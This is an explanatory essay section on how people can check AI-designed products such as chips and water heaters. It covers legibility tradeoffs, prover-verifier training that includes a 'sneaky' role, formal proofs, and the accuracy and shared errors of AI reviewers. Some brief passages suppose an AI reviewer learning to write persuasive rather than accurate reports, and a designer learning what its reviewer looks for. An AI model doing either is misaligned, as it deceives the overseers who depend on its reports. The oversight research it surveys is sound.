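Rules that make a design manufacturable don't guarantee that people can explain it. Gruet notes that Chenna's algorithm produces only layouts that existing foundries can make, yet neither Chenna nor his professor can explain them. Stricter rules could still remove some ambiguities. According to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layered Manufacturable Pixelated Diplexers* (2024), most papers on pixel designs don't specify whether two pixels that touch only at a corner are electrically connected, although this can significantly change how the device performs. If a rule banned such contacts, neither the factory nor the reviewer would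 have to guess.

Prescriptive codes are especially useful for a design system that has no model of people, because the codes contain knowledge about people. US residential codes generally require the gaps in a guardrail to be too small for a 4-inch ball to pass through, so that a small child can't slip through. Software can follow this rule without any model of a child. The FAA also prescribes features where it can't calculate the risk, as with airplane evacuations, which vary too much for anyone to assign them a meaningful probability. For equipment such as emergency lighting, its guidance therefore accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations. But a code covers only the products and dangers that its writers had in mind.

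A complexity penalty adds a term to the water heater's objective:

J(x) + λ·K(x)

where K counts the channels and λ sets the price of each one. Suppose the best exchanger has 1,000 channels and a score of −100, while another has 40 channels and scores −96. Lower scores are better, so the simpler one wins once λ exceeds 4/960, or about 0.004. However, K measures only one aspect of complexity. The software could join the 1,000 channels into a single winding passage, which would count as one channel and be no easier to understand.

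### Why familiar designs get an easier review

Regulators already encourage inspectable designs by asking for less analysis of conventional ones, which closely match approved designs in common use. If a failure would be "major" in the FAA's terms, a manufacturer can usually rely on a review of the design and installation plus a satisfactory service record for similar equipment. It has to list how the new system differs from that equipment and explain why the service record still applies. More serious failures normally require detailed analysis, except in very simple, conventional installations.

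The zero-failure bound gives the number of failure-free hours needed to support a limit on a part's failure rate. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates three million hours annually. If a part never fails, about five weeks of flying would support the limit for major failures, one in 100,000 hours. Supporting the limit for catastrophic failures would take 1,000 years, so most of the confidence that a part meets it has to come from understanding the part rather than from its service record.

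A record also contains only the harms that somebody noticed and traced to the product. Lead solder joined pipes very well, and US plumbers used it for decades before Congress banned it from drinking-water pipes in 1986. The claim that a new design is similar to an older one can also be wrong, as it was for DePuy's ASR hip implant. Still, reviewers can examine a conventional design's record, while an untraceable design has neither a record nor an explanation.

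### What inspectable designs give up

Lee and colleagues describe arguments for and against limiting AI to chip designs people can inspect. Reviewers can trace the reasons for a person's design and compare it with layouts they know. They can't validate an AI's design this way if it works but follows no recognizable pattern. But looser constraints also leave the AI free to find circuits that no engineer would have conceived. Lee and colleagues don't take a side, but they want engineers to learn to write comprehensive checks of a design's behavior and to provide summaries that explain it. These measures would help more with known failures than with hazards nobody has specified.

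Work on radio-frequency chips suggests that loosening design constraints brings real gains. Mao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance*, note that templates make chips easier to model but significantly narrow the range of designs. In a conventional circuit, each structure has one function. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes a single piece of patterned metal that performs four, including combining signals and correcting their timing. Combining functions saves space, but a reviewer can no longer examine each one separately. Chenna's low-noise amplifier, which strengthens incoming signals, reached performance that conventional methods had not, according to Gruet, although each of its stages looks wrong by textbook standards.

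None of this measures how much worse a design gets when it has to follow a template. Chenna's software tries thousands of layouts, whereas an engineer adjusts a known one by hand, so part of the software's advantage may come from trying more layouts. A fair test would search templates and free-form layouts for equally long, using the same chip area and manufacturing process. Gruet's article doesn't describe such a test.

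Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that models people can inspect have to be much less accurate. In 2019 she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterward. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and earlier offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. She reasons that when many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple.

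Some work on language models suggests the same thing. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that readable versions of two standard components each performed as well as the ordinary versions. When the researchers combined them, 78% of the units in one component and 50% of those in the other worked as clear detectors, which leaves much of the model unread.

For at least one physical design, anyone can calculate the cost of simplicity exactly. A frame has to hold a weight at the midpoint between two supports, one of which can slide, and no bar may lie below the line between them. Leaving aside buckling, the lightest possible frame is a semicircular rim with spokes that meet at the weight, like half a bicycle wheel. The engineer Anthony Michell published this solution in 1904. It needs infinitely many bars, so nobody can build it. If k straight pieces replace the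 curved rim, the frame weighs

(2k/π) · tan(π/(2k))

times the minimum.

| Straight pieces in the rim | Bars in total | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 27% |
| 3 | 7 | 10% |
| 4 | 9 | 5% |
| 6 | 13 | 2% |

An engineer can easily follow nine bars, so requiring an inspectable design makes the result about 5% worse here, much as Rudin would expect. The loss was far larger when Krenn's team simplified one gravitational-wave detector, which gave up half its sensitivity.

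Her argument therefore carries over to some physical designs but not all. Data about people are noisy, which limits how much a more complicated model can improve predictions. A physics simulation has no such noise, so small refinements can keep improving a design's performance. An object with a simple shape can also be complicated in other ways. Reviewers can see all nine bars of a frame and still not know that the metal will corrode. Developers could measure how much performance is lost to simplicity in a particular case by repeating the search with increasing values of λ, then plotting the best performance against the number of channels.

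### Training for answers a weaker checker can follow

Developers could train a system to present its work in a form others can check, instead of restricting its designs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a language model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

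The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, and trained it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, called the prover, was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did the same. The researchers then trained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the cycle. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as they could judge the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than it had been at the start. But it was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

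The method might not work if the designer is far more capable than its checkers. It succeeded with verifiers trained using about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. The training also needed an answer key. For a heat exchanger, a simulator could supply the correct heat transfer, but nobody has an answer key for unspecified hazards. The system would therefore learn to make a design's performance easier to check, but not its hazards.

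Kim and Lee largely avoided the tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.0% to 56.9%, while their version of the older method reached only 22.3%. They suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

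Greater ability doesn't seem to make a system's reasoning easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which weaker models were given part of a stronger model's written reasoning and then finished the task. Across 84,000 samples from 12 models, the best-performing models' reasoning was among the least useful to the weaker ones.

Rudin's main objection to explaining opaque models afterward is that the explanation may not match what the model does. A mismatch matters less in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough however the solver found the answer. But a reviewer of a water heater needs an explanation that matches the actual heater, because she uses the explanation to work out what else the heater might do.

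Engineers can test some explanations of this kind. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe free-form chip layouts as ordinary circuits. Sengupta also led the earlier Princeton work on such layouts. Claude identified the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. Its predictions of how eight software-designed layouts would behave had roughly the right shape, but their features were about 16% too low in frequency. It also misjudged the intended frequency of all five layouts designed for 40 gigahertz.

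Zhou and Sengupta simulated the circuits that the model had described and found that most of the error came from the circuits, not from the model's arithmetic. The explanations were therefore partly wrong but still useful. The model then tried to repair seven layouts that had failed their specifications, with five simulations and at most twelve changed pixels per layout. It improved all seven, and five met their specifications. The layouts had only one layer of metal, compared with up to seven in Chenna's designs. Even so, restricting AI designers to templates may rule out designs that engineers could learn to read.

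### Familiar parts and new hazards

Reviewers can inspect a dangerous design and still approve it, as they did with the rods and beams at the Hyatt. Familiar parts that are safe on their own can also create a hazard when a designer combines them. A mixing valve protects bathers from scalds, but it leaves lukewarm water in the pipe beyond it, where *Legionella* can grow if the pipe is long.

An approved list doesn't cover such combinations. A list of 50 parts allows 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and people have experience with only some of them. The FAA warns that failures with minor effects on their own can be catastrophic together. It also cites a working group's concern in 1998 that methods suited to conventional systems might not cover highly integrated ones. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airplane with decades of service, and its fatal hazard came from the way new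 software used a familiar sensor and tail.

A restricted search can also use up every safety margin. Human engineers often round up or choose the next standard size, so their designs tend to exceed many requirements. An optimizer removes this excess if doing so improves the design's score. In the simplest case, where the score and all the limits are linear functions of 20 dimensions, the software can always find a best design that exactly meets at least 20 of the limits. Some of those limits might concern size or price, but others would concern safety.

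If each of 20 safety limits has a 1% chance of being too lax for a new use, a design that barely meets all of them has an 18% chance of being unsafe somewhere. A design that barely meets three and has ample margin on the rest has a 3% chance. Without spare margin, a design also has less protection against reviewers' mistakes, such as missing the weak connection in the Hyatt's original drawings. Developers can set stricter limits for an optimizer than for people, but they would have to guess how much of the safety in older designs came from margin that no rule required.

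Restrictions probably help most when they limit what can reach a person. A list of approved materials would exclude the untested lining, and a mixing valve close to the tap would limit the water temperature whatever happens inside the exchanger. Both would leave the software free to shape the channels. Requiring the channels to follow a template would take away some of that freedom, and the heater could still scald someone who turned the tap down.

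### Who would keep to the restrictions

Companies will have strong reasons to loosen restrictions if free-form designs perform better. Gruet reports that an expert team takes six months to a year to design a radio-frequency chip, and that Chenna's method could cut this to days or two weeks. Gruet puts the cost of chip area at $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimeter, so smaller designs also save money. A company that kept to templates could sell a larger, weaker chip several months after its competitors.

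It could also loosen the rules gradually. Lee and colleagues point out that software can apply a chip's design rules as exact pass-or-fail tests and use the results to reward an AI. But engineers sometimes waive a violation, and that decision depends on experience that companies rarely write down. A manager under pressure could approve one waiver after another without deciding to abandon the restrictions.

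Easier review gives companies a reason to keep conventional designs, but that reason is weakest for the products that reach the most people. Suppose a free-form heat exchanger saves $5 of metal per heater but needs an extra $2 million of analysis before approval. A company that sells 10,000 heaters a year would take 40 years to recover that cost, so it would probably keep the conventional design. A company that sells a million a year would recover it in less than five months.

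## Can machines check what people cannot?

A company that sells a million free-form heaters a year can afford a lot of checking, and machines could do much of it. In formal verification, a program checks a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. In AI review, a model reads the design and looks for problems, as a colleague would. A proof can make people nearly certain of the answer to a narrow question, even if nobody understands the design. An AI reviewer can look for problems that nobody wrote down, but it can also be wrong.

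### A proof about two valves

Suppose the AI's water heater cleans itself. Valve H connects the exchanger to the taps, and valve D connects it to a small tank of descaling acid. The specification requires that the two valves are never open together. If h is 1 when H is open and 0 when it is closed, and d does the same for D, the requirement is

h + d ≤ 1 at every step

An AI wrote the controller, and nobody can follow its code. Engineers could run it for a month without seeing both valves open, but that would only limit how often it happens. A proof covers every possible sequence of commands, and here it needs only three facts:

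- Both valves start closed, so h + d begins at 0.
- Closing a valve never raises the sum.
- The controller sends one command at a time and opens a valve only if the other is closed, so the sum after opening is 1.

No command can therefore take the sum from 1 or less to 2, and the requirement holds however long the heater runs.

A real controller might have 40 on/off variables and about a trillion possible states, so engineers would use a program called a solver to search for a state that satisfies the requirement but from which a single command would open both valves. If no such state exists, some solvers produce a certificate, which is a list of small logical steps that proves it. A much simpler program, called a checker, then verifies each step. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) notes that some checkers have themselves been proved correct. Engineers then have to trust the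 checker and the translation of the controller into logic, but not the solver or the AI that wrote the controller.

Mathematicians use the same approach for proofs that are too long or strange to follow. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes OpenAI's October 6, 2026 release of 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small program check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a checked proof, someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended theorem.

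### Acid in the first glass

That last step is much harder for a heater than for a theorem. When the cleaning ends, the controller closes D and then opens H. The proof is valid because the valves are never open together, but the first glass of water contains whatever acid was left in the exchanger. Engineers could add a variable for leftover acid and prove that H opens only after a rinse, but somebody would first have to realize that people will drink the water.

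The proof also covers only the commands sent to the valves, not their actual positions. If valve H takes three seconds to close and the controller opens valve D after one, both are open for two seconds. Sensors that report each valve's position would help, but the proof would then hold only if the sensors work. For Thompson's evolved circuit, a proof about the wiring diagram might not hold for the chip.

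Formal verification works best for the parts of a design that follow exact rules, such as software and digital logic. It could do much of the work of confirming performance, leaving reviewers more time to look for hazards.

### A reviewer that knows about people

A company could also split the work between two AI systems. A human-blind system designs the heater, and a second system, trained on text about medicine, accidents and daily life, looks for ways the heater could hurt someone. The second system might well flag the acid as a possible hazard. Unlike the automated reviewer of the wind turbine foundation, it would not be limited to a few measures its developers had chosen.

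This arrangement keeps the main advantage of a human-blind designer, which can't aim its mistakes at whatever reviewers overlook, and adds the warnings such a designer can't give. A separate AI reviewer that found as many hazards as the honest designer in the earlier calculation would reduce the risk by the same amount, and it would have no design of its own to get approved.

However, the reviewer now models people, and a system that can predict how children behave in a bathroom can probably also predict what engineers find convincing. If its developers reward it whenever engineers accept its findings, it could learn to write persuasive reports instead of accurate ones. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about a designer that pleases its auditors would then apply to the reviewer.

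Information about people can also reach the designer through the reviewer's feedback. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so 20 rejections carry at most 20 bits. A 2,000-letter written explanation could carry about 2,000 bits, by Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English. Most of that information would be about the heater, but a designer retrained on hundreds of explanations could learn what the reviewer looks for.

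The company could instead give the explanations only to its engineers, who would turn them into physical requirements. The designer could not learn who drinks the water from a requirement like "Rinse with five liters before opening H." A second AI reviewer, whose verdicts never reach the designer, could then check the final version. This would be slower than letting the two systems communicate, and a company in a hurry might stop doing it.

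### How many errors AI reviewers find

Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on physical designs. The evidence comes mostly from computer code, scientific papers and factual questions, where researchers can plant errors or look up the right answer.

In an early OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code and compared it with experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each example. The model caught more planted bugs than the contractors did. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

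Litvak (2026) gave more recent models a harder test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. An AI judged which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked the results.

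The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility of unreported measures. An unspecified hazard is similar because the heater's documents omit something but are otherwise correct.

A model may also have to make many comments to catch errors. GPT-5.5 made 512, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not check whether its comments on other matters were valid. At an hour per comment, an engineer would need more than a working week to investigate the comments on one document.

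*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does address validity. In it, scientists rated 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the combined measure, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had raised. But the AI reviewers often lost track of material spread over long papers and several files, which would be a serious weakness when reviewing 42 shop drawings.

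*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This is weak evidence about missed errors, since people who miss an error can't fault a review for missing it too.

### Combining people and machines

A person and a machine that make different mistakes could correct each other, but it is hard to know which to believe. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested using an AI's confidence to determine when people should help. The AI system, at Google DeepMind, checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right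 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters also saw the evidence the AI had found. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a company would have to keep testing whether its own arrangement still worked.

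Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had less success on a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. Their 416 raters, working without help in groups of three, were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Picking the right answer whenever either the raters or the model had it would have given 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better.

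Raters were also less useful as a check on the AI when they had AI help. On questions the model got wrong, unaided groups were right about 36% of the time. With either of two kinds of AI help, that fell to between 20% and 22%. The researchers did not design this comparison to prove cause and effect, but it fits the earlier evidence on automation bias.

Jain and colleagues' method also depends on the AI being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. An AI reviewer that does not consider leftover acid would not be uncertain about it, so it would not ask for help.

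### When two models make the same mistake

A company could add more AI reviewers instead of people, since each costs so little. In Litvak's results, at least one of the eleven systems on the leaderboard caught 93 in 100 errors, but all eleven missed the other seven. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Their misses were unlikely to be independent, because some errors are harder than others for any reader and several of the systems came from the same company.

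*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree on a wrong answer. It compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the two best models may not be very independent reviewers.

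Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. An AI reviewer could approve a hazardous design for the same reason. If the designer and the reviewer both learned from old manuals that a certain solder is safe, the reviewer would not flag it. Schweidtmann and Demeyer, writing about chemical plants, do not consider a reviewing agent truly independent if it runs on the same model as the designer.

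These models are now old, but Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer ones. The errors of two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. On the questions reserved for testing, the two models were both wrong on the same question about 25% of the time, compared with 21 to 22% for a model and a human group. If two sources each got 36% of the questions wrong and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 13%. People were therefore slightly better second reviewers than another model.

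A company could measure how often models share errors before choosing a reviewer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. A human-blind designer should share few wrong answers with a language model because the two learned from different data. Two language models reviewing its designs would probably share more wrong answers with each other.

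### Asking the same AI twice

A single AI is even less independent when it reviews its own work. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (Young, 2026) describes a physicist's long conversation with Claude about a particle detector for a proposed collider near Geneva. Claude first suggested measuring particle energies with a liquefied gas. Young asked how thick the cold vessel around it would be. The vessel's walls turned out to cancel the advantage in precision, so Claude switched to crystals.

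In another exchange, Claude left out an effect that helps explain why a certain gas works well in detectors. When Young named the effect, Claude explained it correctly, so it had the knowledge but had not connected it to the problem. Young concludes that Claude could not independently verify its own reasoning or catch its errors as a second expert might. It rarely raised concerns about anything he hadn't questioned, so it tended to miss the same problems he did.

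This was one conversation, not a measured test, and Claude had no web access. Claude also mostly answered questions, whereas a company could tell a reviewer to attack the design. The reviewer could work through the 36 combinations of boundary crossings and life-cycle stages, which would supply some of the questions Young had to think of himself.

### AI inside a regulator

Regulators have started using AI in their own work too. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff. According to the agency, Elsa helps them review trial protocols, summarize reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The announcement gave no error rate. The following month, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent research.

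These reports don't show how often Elsa makes mistakes, and summarizing a file is easier than finding a hazard that the file omits. The FDA could measure Elsa's accuracy by planting errors in old applications, as Litvak did with papers. The agency would also need to know which models the manufacturers use, because if a manufacturer and its regulator rely on the same model, their reviews are less independent than they look.

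### A separate check for each task

Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, proposed in October 2026 that companies choose a form of assurance for each task in a project instead of deciding whether to trust AI in general. For each task, engineers would record the requirement, who or what does the work, how they decide whether to accept the result, and what happens if they reject it. The table applies the proposal to the water heater.

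| How the company accepts the result | Possible task |
|---|---|
| A program checks the AI's output against an approved rule | Valve control |
| A statistical test, calibrated on earlier outputs, decides | Summaries of routine inspections |
| A named engineer decides, with AI advice or an AI draft | Completeness of the hazard list |
| Established software does the work without AI | Stress in the casing |
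| People do the work without AI | Visits to households |

The statistical test is limited by the zero-failure bound, so it needs a long series of similar outputs, which a single new heater design doesn't provide.

Tan tried the framework on part of an airplane wing, with the work divided into 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the part's shape, and the shape passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The rule Tan had approved for judging these stresses excluded a zone near the clamped end, where the simulation was likely to produce unreliable peaks.

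The highest stress outside that zone appeared at the opposite end, which Tan had not anticipated. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when the software used a finer grid. That was still about half the limit of 469, but the rule allowed a change of at most 5%, so the result went to Tan for a decision instead of passing. The rule caught the change because it covered everything outside the excluded zone. A broad rule can therefore catch an unexpected problem in a quantity that somebody already calculates, but no rule about stress would detect acid in the water.

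The framework includes a formula that shows how much such omissions matter. If the checking program makes no mistakes, and rejected work goes to a process as good as the old one, the share of acceptable results changes by

P · (q − γ)

where P is the share of AI outputs that pass the check and q is the share of those cases in which the old process would have failed the real requirement. The last term, γ, is the share of passing outputs that fail the real requirement anyway. Suppose 90% pass, the old process would have failed in 5% of those cases, and 8% of the passing designs have a hazard that the check omits. The share of acceptable designs then falls by 2.7 percentage points, even though the program checked everything correctly.

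Unspecified hazards belong in γ if the real requirement is something broad, such as a heater that is safe for a household. Tan accepts that γ may be impossible to estimate and that approving a rule does not make γ zero.

Tan also warns against dividing the work too neatly. If programs check the formal rules and engineers look only at what they believe is left, anything outside both groups is "checked by no one". The framework therefore requires evidence that the tasks together cover the whole requirement, and a person usually has to judge whether they do. The valve check would not catch the leftover acid, so catching it would depend on the engineer who approves the hazard list, who could have complete paperwork and still miss it. All 17 of Tan's records met the framework's conditions before the run that exposed the gap in the stress rule.
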